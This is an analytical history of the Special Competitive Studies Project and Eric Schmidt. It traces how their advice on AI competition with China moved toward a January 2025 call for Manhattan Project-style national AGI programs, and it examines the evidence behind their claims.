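# The Special Competitive Studies Project and Eric Schmidt: from AI competition toward deterrence and restraint

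## The commission, its successor and the terms of the debate

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that treats artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies as matters of national competition, above all with China. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, founded SCSP in October 2021 and chairs it. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal commission that Schmidt had also chaired and that closed the same month.

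In early 2025 SCSP and its chair, Eric Schmidt, published opposite advice on whether the US government should launch a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In January SCSP asked the president for programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In March Schmidt and two co-authors from outside SCSP argued against such a program. Only SCSP's own documents can show whether it has since moved toward Schmidt's position, which is a separate question from whether he changed his.

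### The commission and its report

Congress created NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets military policy. Its mandate included national competitiveness, research funding, workforce training, ethics and the risks of military use, according to the *Preface* to its final report. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the commissioners. The fifteen commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business, all senior figures at companies that sell computing to the government. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, had been chief of staff to the national security adviser H.R. McMaster.

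The commissioners delivered their 756-page final report in March 2021. In its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They judged China to be an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its aim of overtaking the United States within a decade. They called on the United States to "embrace the AI competition" and win it.

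The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* divides its advice into defense and competition. On defense, the commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025, because human operators without AI could not keep pace with drone swarms or automated cyberattacks. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they thought it was neither feasible nor in the American interest. But they saw a risk that unchecked use of such weapons could accidentally escalate a crisis. They therefore advised Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to open talks with competitors about how AI affects crisis stability.

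The commission's proposals for competition were expensive. The commissioners asked Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president, a digital service academy to train government technologists, and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Schmidt and Work put the federal cost of reviving chip manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending overall. They worried about chips because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones.

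NSCAI wanted the United States to win without cutting China off. Its *Chapter 9* called for "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors, warned that severing ties wholesale could seriously harm Americans, and proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology. The commissioners expected joint work on problems such as climate change to continue alongside the rivalry.

AGI had almost no part in any of this. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* lists "more general" AI as one of five research frontiers, alongside topics such as human-machine teaming and computing on small devices, and observes that AI had so far shown deep but narrow skills. The executive summary does not propose building AGI. It opens by rejecting the comparison with the race to the moon, because AI is a field of many fields rather than a single breakthrough. On that view, no country can win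 the AI competition by reaching one goal first. The later dispute over a national AGI program rests on the opposite assumption, that a single system could decide the competition.

The report drew attention in Washington. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's general counsel until 2020, contrasted it with the many reports that government ignores, and credited its authors, its writing and its subject for the difference. Congress had already adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations in the defense act for 2021.

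Civil-liberties advocates were more critical. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Winters (2022) accused the commissioners of merely professing support for privacy and accountability while pressing for money. That is a little harsh, since the executive summary does call for a civil-liberties task force and for redress when government AI harms someone. But EPIC had asked for binding legal limits on AI, and the summary proposes none. EPIC also had to sue before the commission opened its meetings and records to the public, even though the commissioners name transparency in the preface as one of their two guiding principles.

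### From commission to think tank

NSCAI closed on October 1, 2021, and four days later Schmidt announced its successor. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the commission's report would carry on, now with Schmidt's backing.

SCSP's leadership, as announced in *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), overlaps heavily with the commission's. Schmidt became chair and Bajraktari chief executive. Work joined the board of advisors, along with Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Congress was setting up NSCAI. Of the 23 staff members listed on SCSP's team page as of December 2025, 14 had worked at NSCAI, including the chief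 operating officer, the chief of staff and the legal director. Four former commissioners are or have been expert advisors to SCSP.

Unlike NSCAI, SCSP was privately funded. NSCAI had been a public body and, at least after EPIC's lawsuit, was subject to the rules on open meetings and records. In a notice about its first board meeting, SCSP (2021) described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund, another private foundation. Winters gives the parent's full name, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and calls SCSP "a privatized version" of the commission. The phrase is polemical, but it fits the facts about people and funding. SCSP does not have to report to Congress or answer to an appointing official. Schmidt both chairs SCSP and funds it through his family's foundation, which makes any divergence between Schmidt and SCSP more surprising.

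SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led before he became national security adviser and secretary of state. That project brought together people from business, the military and universities to write reports on foreign policy, defense and domestic questions. AI Today (2025), a magazine that promoted SCSP's annual expo, credits Kissinger with the idea of reviving the model for AI and "the threat from China". Kissinger and Schmidt knew each other well, and in 2021 they published a book, *The Age of AI*, with Daniel Huttenlocher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The magazine also traces the Rockefeller project's influence through four presidencies, from Kennedy's to Ford's. This is a flattering account from a friendly source, but it shows that SCSP hoped to become a private group whose reports set the terms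 of debate for whoever holds office. SCSP's first reports, in 2022 and 2023, covered the broader technology competition.

### Schmidt's other roles

Schmidt began advising the Pentagon in 2016 as founding chairman of its Defense Innovation Board. He co-founded the philanthropy Schmidt Futures in 2017, and he writes books and papers on AI and world politics. He also invests in AI companies, and this role has drawn the most criticism.

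In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped to write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. A week later, Protocol published an article on his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, described both outlets' findings in a letter that December to the secretary of defense, Lloyd Austin (Senator Warren's office, 2022). By Protocol's count, Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. Innovation Endeavors had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won work from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt still chaired NSCAI. CNBC had found that he also had a personal stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. Warren saw "a clear conflict of interest", since the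 commission's advice could send federal money toward companies its chair had invested in. She asked Austin whether Schmidt had received any waiver from the ethics rules and whether anyone had told him to sell the Beacon stake or recuse himself.

Schmidt's Beacon investment was undisclosed only to the public. Warren's letter acknowledges that he disclosed it to the government. Winters, writing some months before the CNBC report, says Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it when EPIC requested it. On this evidence, officials could examine the conflict but outsiders could not. The evidence does not show that an investment changed a recommendation, and the fifteen commissioners reached the report by consensus. Moore and Horvitz took conflicts seriously enough to abstain on two chapters, according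 to VentureBeat.

A second complaint concerns China. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability announced in *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024) that Schmidt's private foundation had put nearly $17 million into a fund feeding Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group, while he led NSCAI. When the Tech Transparency Project, the group's research arm, asked for a response, SCSP declined to comment and Schmidt Futures did not reply. Schmidt's stakes in American defense start-ups give him a reason to play up the Chinese threat, but money in Chinese firms gives him a reason to play it down. Readers can fairly discount his advice because of these interests, but it is hard to predict from his portfolio alone what he would advise.

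### The vocabulary of the dispute

People who argue over AGI often mean different things by it. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The guide traces an early version to a 1997 discussion of international security, which required that a system be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, set a higher bar in November 2024 when it called for a Manhattan Project-like program. MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

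That last definition comes close to superintelligence, which here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for policy because AGI in the ordinary sense would give a government something like a very large supply of capable workers, while sole control of a superintelligence might let it dominate every rival. Fear of that outcome drives the arguments about deterrence. Someone can favor a program to build AGI and dread a race to superintelligence, although AGI may lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems take over AI research.

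Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, most of it provided by specialized chips in data centers. The NSCAI commissioners counted it as one layer of a stack that also includes talent, data and algorithms. Governments focus on compute because chips are physical goods that few factories can make, while algorithms can be sent abroad by email.

Export controls are government limits on selling such goods abroad. In NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, the commissioners wanted them to keep sensitive equipment away from strategic competitors and slow those competitors' efforts to build their own industries. They urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse, as a rule, licenses to sell China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. They also called the existing controls "imperfect instruments". Controls that are too loose let a rival get the technology,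 but tightening them too far deprives domestic firms of the sales that fund their next generation of products.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker too great. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which works only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. When two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, neither gains by striking. This standoff is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). It does not protect against accidents or a leader who misreads a warning. It would also end if one state learned to find every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile, because the other could no longer retaliate. In 2021 the commissioners discussed nuclear weapons mainly to argue that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. By 2025 Schmidt was using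 the nuclear standoff as a model for rivalry over AI itself.

### Whose position a document states

In a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, SCSP advised the United States to set up "moonshot" programs to drive AGI innovation, modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. The memo carries only SCSP's name. The March paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, has three authors: Schmidt; Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They argued that the United States should not pursue AGI through a government-backed push like the Manhattan Project (Fortune, 2025).

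Documents that SCSP issues in its own name state its position, while a paper that Schmidt signs with outside co-authors states the position of its signatories and is evidence about SCSP only if SCSP adopts it. Differences between the two therefore don't show that SCSP reversed itself within two months. Likewise, the January memo shouldn't be read as Schmidt's personal view merely because he chairs and funds SCSP. His letter with Work in the NSCAI report presents the findings of the whole commission, since the two men signed it as chair and vice chair.

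Press coverage tends to blur the distinction between Schmidt's views and SCSP's. In June 2025 Goldman (2025), covering SCSP's expo in Washington for Fortune, placed Schmidt at the center of an event with panels on winning the "AI innovation race". Three months earlier, he had published a paper with Wang and Hendrycks that argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can want his country to lead in AI and still oppose one way of racing. But a panel at an SCSP event is weak evidence of what Schmidt thinks about AGI, and his paper is weak evidence of what SCSP thinks.

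## 2021 to 2023: the case for winning the technology competition

In SCSP's first two years, its reports and Schmidt's own writing made nearly the same case. A country that leads in the most important technologies gains economic and military power, and its lead grows because each advance helps it make the next. The years to 2030 would decide who led, and so whether democratic or authoritarian states set the terms for everyone else. The United States therefore had to organize itself quickly to win.

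SCSP first set out this case at length in September 2022, in *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. Schmidt and Bajraktari signed the preface, which calls competition "SCSP's organizing principle."

### What losing would mean

The report's introduction describes a future in which China has won the technology competition. China captures trillions of dollars and most of the new jobs from the next wave of technologies. Countries that rely on Chinese networks, including American allies, no longer dare to oppose Beijing in a crisis. The American military loses its technological edge, and China annexes Taiwan. Beijing then cuts off advanced chips and rare earth minerals, which cripples the US armed forces and causes a depression in the United States. SCSP called this outcome plausible. Axios put the economic loss in its headline,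 *Losing tech race with China could cost U.S. trillions* (2022), but the scenario includes no calculation to support that figure.

SCSP's figures on dependence are firmer. Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, and 98 percent of the chips the Pentagon needed were built, assembled or packaged in what SCSP called "the PRC's shadow", meaning China's. These figures show that an interruption would do enormous harm, but they are little evidence of how likely one is. In the scenario, it happens only after China has taken Taiwan.

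SCSP also pointed to China's spending, which included nearly $250 billion on industrial policy in 2019 alone and a $2.7 trillion campaign to build digital infrastructure. Spending on this scale is good evidence of China's intent but weaker evidence of its success. Beijing had spent years trying to make its own AI chips, but SCSP reported in *Generative AI* (2023) that the American company Nvidia had held as much as 95 percent of the Chinese market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models.

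In 2022, SCSP judged that China led in 5G wireless networks, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. It judged that the United States had modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space and cloud computing, and a small lead in AI that China was quickly closing. In a footnote, SCSP acknowledged that experts disagreed about such comparisons and described its judgments as initial.

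The step from technology to political order has the least support. SCSP asserted that countries dependent on Chinese technology were already voting differently in international bodies and changing their positions on Taiwan, but it cited no study there. The causation could also run the other way, since governments already close to Beijing may be more willing to buy Chinese networks. SCSP itself observed that India and Indonesia, two of the three largest democracies, were asserting intrusive control over digital information, which suggests that a country's internet freedom depends on more than where its equipment comes from.

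Schmidt described the contest in more commercial terms. USNI News (2022) reported that his idea of winning focused on platforms, and that he worried about relying on those dominated by non-Western firms. His examples were TikTok and Huawei, the Chinese company that had outpaced American firms in 5G.

### Why the deadline was 2030

SCSP gave several reasons for treating 2025 to 2030 as the decisive period. Companies and countries would settle on the dominant platforms for AI, biotechnology and new energy sources in those years, and would find it hard to switch later. China was building the capacity for a full-scale invasion of Taiwan. Its aging population and slowing economy would close its window of opportunity by the end of the decade, unless technology offset these problems. A new U.S. presidential term would begin in 2025, and only one full congressional cycle remained before then.

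These four timelines are separate, and they don't all support the same conclusion. For the claim about Taiwan, SCSP cited a report on testimony by General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected China to want the capability to invade by 2027 but saw no near-term intent to do so. For the claim about China's closing window, it cited a study it had commissioned from a consultancy, Fathom. Even if Fathom was right, the United States could hope to outlast a rival whose prospects worsen after 2030. SCSP's answer was that Chinese leaders who saw the window closing might take greater risks before it did. That is a reason to strengthen deterrence over Taiwan in the short term, but it does not show that whoever leads in AI in 2030 will lead permanently.

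### Innovation power

The claim that a technological lead lasts depends on the idea that leads compound. Schmidt developed this idea in *Innovation Power*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs in early 2023. He began with Ukraine, which had moved its government data to the cloud and used commercial satellites to stay connected after Russia invaded. He defined innovation power as the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, and treated it as a source of military strength, economic leverage and cultural appeal. States have always used inventions to gain power, but Schmidt saw AI as new because it speeds up discovery itself, including discoveries that improve AI.

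SCSP took up this argument in its September 2023 report, subtitled *The Future of Innovation Power*. It cited Schmidt's essay for the definition, and again when it proposed a fund to free some research money from one-year budgets. SCSP openly adopted its chair's wish to outpace China, his belief in self-reinforcing progress, and his call for a larger federal role.

SCSP called the self-reinforcing process a "flywheel". People first combine generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with fields such as biotechnology and energy to create new applications. Others see what the applications can do, and companies and governments change their plans to exploit them. The resulting investment improves the chips, data, algorithms and talent that AI depends on, and the cycle starts again.

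Some evidence supported this. SCSP's best example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within a year of its publication in July 2021, researchers had used it to predict structures for nearly every known protein. SCSP acknowledged that this depended on existing public datasets, and that most other fields had nothing comparable. It also conceded that developers might run out of new data to train larger models.

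But AI can accelerate science without giving one country a permanent lead. SCSP concluded that the nations that first used generative AI to out-innovate their rivals were "unlikely to be caught." In the same report, it expected most AI capabilities to spread rapidly, and even the most advanced to spread over time through leaks or release by their developers. It considered the spread of open-source models irreversible. If that was right, a follower could copy much of what the leader had discovered. SCSP also named 5G and hypersonic weapons as technologies in which the United States had once been ahead, which counts against the idea of a permanent lead.

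The two claims can both be true if the lasting advantage comes from using AI well rather than from inventing it. SCSP leaned toward this view when it wrote that leadership in a general-purpose technology depends on a society's willingness to adapt and adopt. A country could then keep its lead even after its rivals had similar models. But it would have to keep using AI well in thousands of companies and government offices, and inventing the technology first would guarantee much less.

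### What SCSP asked for after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after SCSP's first report. SCSP convened a task force on generative AI under Andrew Moore, the former NSCAI commissioner, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The task force met three times in the spring of 2023 and included some of the companies building the most advanced models. SCSP's staff then wrote the September report with supervised help from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

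By then the American lead looked larger. Chinese models appeared to be at least a few months behind, and American AI start-ups had raised $47 billion in private capital in 2022, compared with $13.5 billion for Chinese ones. SCSP still warned against complacency and proposed eight "national moves". Several revived NSCAI's ideas, including a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. Others included opening the national laboratories' supercomputers to start-ups, briefing senior officials regularly on AI and speeding up research grants.

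SCSP's largest request was for federal research spending to reach 1 percent of gross domestic product by 2026, which meant adding about $83 billion over two years. To justify this, it cited Fathom's estimate that each additional federal dollar raises total American research spending by eight dollars, because private investment follows. At that rate, $83 billion would produce about $660 billion in research, well over half of what the country was spending in a year, and one consultancy's estimate is not enough evidence for a return that large.

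SCSP also proposed several "moonshots", government-led projects with ambitious goals:

- "AlphaStrategy" would join predictive models of economic, military and diplomatic affairs into a system that advises the government's top national security officials.
- A science platform, perhaps at a national laboratory, would use a large language model to speed up research from design to testing.
- "MedShield" would be a round-the-clock command system in the Defense Department for detecting and answering biological threats.

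To support the first, SCSP cited a commercial model that had predicted the start of Russia's war in Ukraine almost to the day. One correct prediction is weak evidence without a count of the wars the model predicted that never happened.

SCSP did worry about where the competition might lead, and compared the world of 2023 to the years before the First World War. One of its two objectives was to avoid "a destabilizing AI arms race". It was particularly concerned that states might use coercion to build or protect an advantage in AI. It proposed dialogue, transparency, shared rules and enforceable consequences concerning AI weapons. But its other objective was for the United States and its allies to lead in AI and write the rules. SCSP did not explain why China would accept this, especially if China also believed that the first country to master the technology could never be caught.

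### Regulating uses

At home, SCSP wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI. It first set out this approach in its 2022 report, which recommended governing AI sector by sector, relying mainly on existing regulators, focusing on uses with serious consequences, and supplementing the law with voluntary measures. This is sensible because a medical regulator is better placed than a general AI agency to judge a diagnostic tool, and an error in a cancer screening matters more than one in a film recommendation.

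Some problems affect several sectors, so in June 2023 SCSP (2023) published a memo on where the government might put a new AI authority. It could be a standalone agency, an office in an existing department or a unit in the Executive Office of the President. The summary, *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), gives the authority two tasks, which it could do itself or help others do. It would set the requirements for identifying high-consequence uses across the government and the rules for AI tools in that class. It would also review individual tools brought to it for classification. A standalone agency would concentrate expertise and institutional memory. Wherever it was placed, the authority would need enough skilled staff to do the work without falling under the influence of the industry it oversaw.

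Three months later, in its September report, SCSP treated the central authority as less urgent. It ranked its governance proposals by urgency, with protecting the 2024 elections from AI-generated disinformation first and the central authority fourth, as something to consider "over time". In the meantime, SCSP said, existing regulators needed a common way to decide which uses of AI deserved their attention.

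SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does much of its work for the US government, published such a method in November 2023 as the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*. Under the approach set out in the September report, a regulator would list a use's possible benefits and harms under headings such as physical health, physical injury and loss of liberty, then estimate the size of each from its likelihood and the scope of its effects. For software that ranks patients for treatment, a health regulator would weigh faster care for some against the danger of wrongly delaying others. Regulators could make the assessment when they foresaw an application, when a company was developing or proposing one, or after a system already in use had a serious effect. White House offices would issue the guidance so that agencies applied it consistently.

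SCSP's proposal would have regulated applications with large effects on society rather than licensing powerful models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". SCSP's approach spared small developers a licensing process that large companies could more easily afford, but it gave regulators little to act on while a company was training a very capable general system for which nobody had yet chosen a use. SCSP did want a law requiring companies to disclose information about commercial generative models and their training data. This would have reached developers earlier, though disclosure alone would not have let the government stop a training run.

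### The place of AGI

The introduction and agenda of SCSP's 2022 report based the case for winning entirely on chips, networks, biotechnology, energy and existing kinds of AI. After ChatGPT, SCSP added AGI as a reason for urgency. In a 2023 report, it wrote that AGI was looming "on the horizon" and compared the moment to 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the power of the atom. It cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-4, as evidence that AGI was approaching. Those experiments tested what one model could already do, so they were poor grounds for predicting when AGI would arrive. SCSP still called AGI a "theoretical concept" in a footnote to the same report.

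SCSP's discussion of risk also did not address controlling such a system. SCSP defined misalignment as a gap between what a user intends and what a model generates, and gave bias, factual errors and missed context as examples.

Schmidt went further in his Foreign Affairs essay. He thought AGI was years or perhaps decades away, but expected the first country to build it to gain a massive advantage, because it could use AGI to design better versions and pull ahead in every other science. He likened this advantage to the United States' brief nuclear superiority in the late 1940s. In this most extreme form of the compounding argument, a single invention decides the competition, an idea NSCAI had rejected two years earlier.

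SCSP's proposals did not yet reflect this idea. It cited the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as proof that the government could "achieve the unthinkable when the moment demands it." But its 2023 moonshots would all have applied AI to particular problems, and none aimed to build AGI. SCSP did not ask for a program to build AGI until January 2025.

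## 2024 to January 2025: the call for a national AGI program

In May 2024, SCSP proposed a task force to work out what AGI would require and how it would change the country. By January 2025, it was calling for several programs in the style of the Manhattan Project, a computing cluster on a military base and plans for attacking hostile AGI systems. During 2024, Schmidt told interviewers that people might have to switch off AI systems that learned to improve themselves.

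### From a task force to an "AGI presidency"

The task force comes from SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), a strategy modeled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper behind the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. SCSP replaced the Soviet Union with an "Axis of Disruptors" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It considered whether the United States should carry on as before or withdraw from the world, but chose a third option, mobilizing the technology, economies and armed forces of the free world.

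SCSP expected AGI to arrive through accumulated improvements, perhaps without any single breakthrough. Companies were moving toward agents, AI systems that take actions to pursue a goal set by a person, and these would gain longer memories, more software tools and the ability to make and follow plans. Larger scale and learning from the real world might then produce one or more central models that could do virtually any task, with knowledge "that exceeds all of humanity." SCSP noted that some people would call this AGI, though it is a higher standard than matching a person, and conceded that the definition was still shifting. A government trying to reach AGI first would need to know what counts as AGI, and if progress is as gradual as SCSP expected, there may be no clear moment when anyone reaches it.

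SCSP wanted American preparations for AGI to respect the country's laws and values, but thought that discussion of AGI must not "predominantly focus on the risks", because rivals meant to build it first. It also said it was counterproductive to keep testing each policy by imagining how an enemy might escalate, which it called "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation". But a rival's ambition justifies playing down the risks only if they fall mainly on whoever comes second. If AGI could harm everyone, including the country that builds it, a race makes the risks more urgent.

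The recommendation itself was modest. The task force would bring together people from Congress, the executive branch, industry, civil society and universities to write a national strategy with four objectives:

- assess what AGI requires, what stands in the way and how capable potential adversaries are;
- plan for its effects on work, education, society and world politics;
- propose policies to govern how people build and use it;
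- set up joint research and shared standards with allies.

SCSP was bolder about other technologies. It called for national programs to connect fusion pilot plants to the electricity grid, build 500 advanced factories, combine several kinds of computing hardware, and send data by laser through air, space and water. Each program would have a manager accountable for its results. SCSP also revived MedShield, its 2023 plan for a biological defense system.

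The strategy's one concrete step toward AGI is the task force. SCSP's press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, gave a different impression by putting AGI first among six technologies that would each get a national moonshot program.

SCSP's May 2024 proposal on AGI drew openly on the writing of its chair, Schmidt. In a footnote, SCSP quoted *The Age of AI*, in which he, Kissinger and Huttenlocher had called for a commission to keep the United States competitive in AI and to study its cultural implications. SCSP wanted the task force to do both. Schmidt and Bajraktari also signed the document's dedication to Kissinger, who had died the previous November.

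On September 30, 2024, Bajraktari published an article in Foreign Policy titled *The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency is Coming*. The title presented AGI as something the winner of that November's election would face in office. SCSP used the phrase in its January 2025 memo, whose objective was "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency". The memo cites Bajraktari's article but none of Schmidt's books or essays.

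### The Review Commission's recommendation

By then the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, had already called for a national program. The Washington Times (2024) reported in November that the top recommendation in the commission's annual report was for Congress to establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

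The commission's recommendation gave the idea official standing about two months before SCSP took it up. It is less clear whether SCSP got the idea from the commission. None of the memo's 26 footnotes cites the commission, and SCSP had invoked the Manhattan Project in its own reports since 2023.

Objections came quickly and were of two kinds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, rejected the goal. Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race" and the proposed project a growing threat to American national security. A country gains nothing by building AGI first if nobody can control it.

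Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Manhattan Project too narrowly focused to copy. They preferred the Apollo program, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society. Their point has some force, because a bomb program had to deliver a weapon to one customer, while most of the gains from AGI would depend on businesses, schools and agencies learning to use it. But it doesn't answer Tegmark's objection, since an Apollo program for AGI would still be a race.

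### How SCSP measured the race

SCSP addressed its AGI memo to Donald Trump's transition team, publishing it online as *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memo was part of a series that Bajraktari introduced in a cover letter, *Seizing the Tech Future*. He gave the series one overarching goal, putting the country on a path to win the AI competition, and asked whether the United States was ready for AGI's "potential societal and geopolitical impacts". The AGI memo covers organization, money and security, but not jobs or schools, which eight months earlier SCSP had wanted the task force to study.

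SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" to arrive in 2025. The levels come from a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who treat AGI as a matter of degree and count chatbots such as ChatGPT as an early form of it. SCSP acknowledged that "virtuoso" AGI, which in that paper means AI better than 99 percent of skilled adults, did not yet exist. SCSP was therefore using the term more loosely than is common, and readers who had the common definition in mind would find the forecast more dramatic than it was. The memo's urgency came from this forecast, but SCSP supported the timing weakly, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, whose company stood to gain from the expectation, and Bajraktari's own article.

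SCSP then compared the United States and China at three levels. The first was the current state of AI, which it judged by models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications. American private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times China's, and Americans founded 897 AI companies that year. SCSP worried that the American share of patents and papers might fall as large companies became more secretive about their research. It also reported that V3, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and a recent version of Meta's Llama.

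V3's result casts doubt on the measures presented alongside it. If private investment reliably showed who is ahead, a Chinese start-up should not have been able to match GPT-4o. Private investment figures also exclude state funding, which plays a larger part in China.

SCSP put China ahead at the second level, national ambition. It named two research centers that openly pursue AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and pointed to Xi Jinping's aim for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States had no explicitly named national AGI program. The closest thing SCSP could find was a $2 billion campaign that the Pentagon's research agency had announced more than six years earlier. SCSP complained that the Biden administration preferred "pilot programs" to moonshots.

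This is the weakest part of the comparison. SCSP cited the two institutes' own websites for its claims about them, and a 2017 plan on AI in general for its claim about Xi's aim. It gave no budget or staff numbers for either institute, so readers cannot tell whether they amount to a national effort or to two well-connected laboratories. The comparison also counts only government programs and leaves out the American companies that were pursuing AGI with their own money, which may be why the US government had no program of its own.

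On the third level, infrastructure, SCSP found that each country led in some areas. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, compared with about 4,439 in the United States, and by mid-2023 it had more than 3 million 5G base stations to carry AI services to users. Its government had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, by SCSP's estimate at least twice the American federal figure. The United States had half of the world's largest data centers, and its companies made nearly half of global chip sales. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60 percent of the cloud computing market.

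The electricity figures compare total output, which is a poor guide to how much power a new data center can get. China has about four times as many people as the United States and far more heavy industry to supply. The limits on AI are the spare capacity near a planned site and the time it takes to connect to the grid. Training AI also requires chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The comparison of chip subsidies is out of date because SCSP took it from a 2020 study, published two years before the CHIPS and Science Act committed tens of billions of federal dollars to American chip plants.

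The figures support a narrower conclusion than SCSP's. They show that China could build a great deal of computing infrastructure if it obtained the chips, but not that it was close to AGI or that its government was pursuing AGI on a scale that only a Manhattan Project could match.

### Moonshots, a base and a bank

SCSP's main request was for a series of parallel moonshots "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes." It reasoned that AGI "is not a pure hardware game", unlike the space race, so the government could afford several attempts at once and raise the odds that one would succeed. Running several attempts is sensible when the best method is uncertain. The Manhattan Project did the same, producing both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which would yield a bomb sooner.

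The claim about cost is harder to accept. SCSP had just devoted a third of its comparison to power plants, chips and data centers, which suggests that hardware matters a good deal. Each moonshot would need its own hardware or a share of a common supply. SCSP called its spending plans "conservative" and "affordable" but did not estimate the cost of a single program.

The government's role is also unclear. "Acquiring" could mean building AGI in a federal laboratory or buying it from OpenAI or Google. In the podcast that presented the memo, SCSP's *AGI with PJ Maykish*, the models are the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed. The Manhattan Project was a secret program under army command, whereas under Warp Speed drug companies developed the vaccines with government funding and advance orders. SCSP left the choice open, and near the end of the memo it listed "the nationalization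 issue" among the matters for the government to clarify.

The most concrete proposal was a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military installation in the region. SCSP argued that the site would give officials ready access to AGI applications designed for national advantage, and that the armed forces could build quickly because they have their own engineers and face fewer permit delays. A general would run the project under the president's AI czar, an arrangement modeled on Operation Warp Speed.

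SCSP proposed two new groups to direct the wider effort. The first was a steering committee that would sit for six months and report directly to the president. SCSP modeled it on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists helped start American work on radar and the atomic bomb. The second, meant for the longer term, was a small team of technology strategists in the vice president's office. NSCAI had proposed something similar in 2021, a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president.

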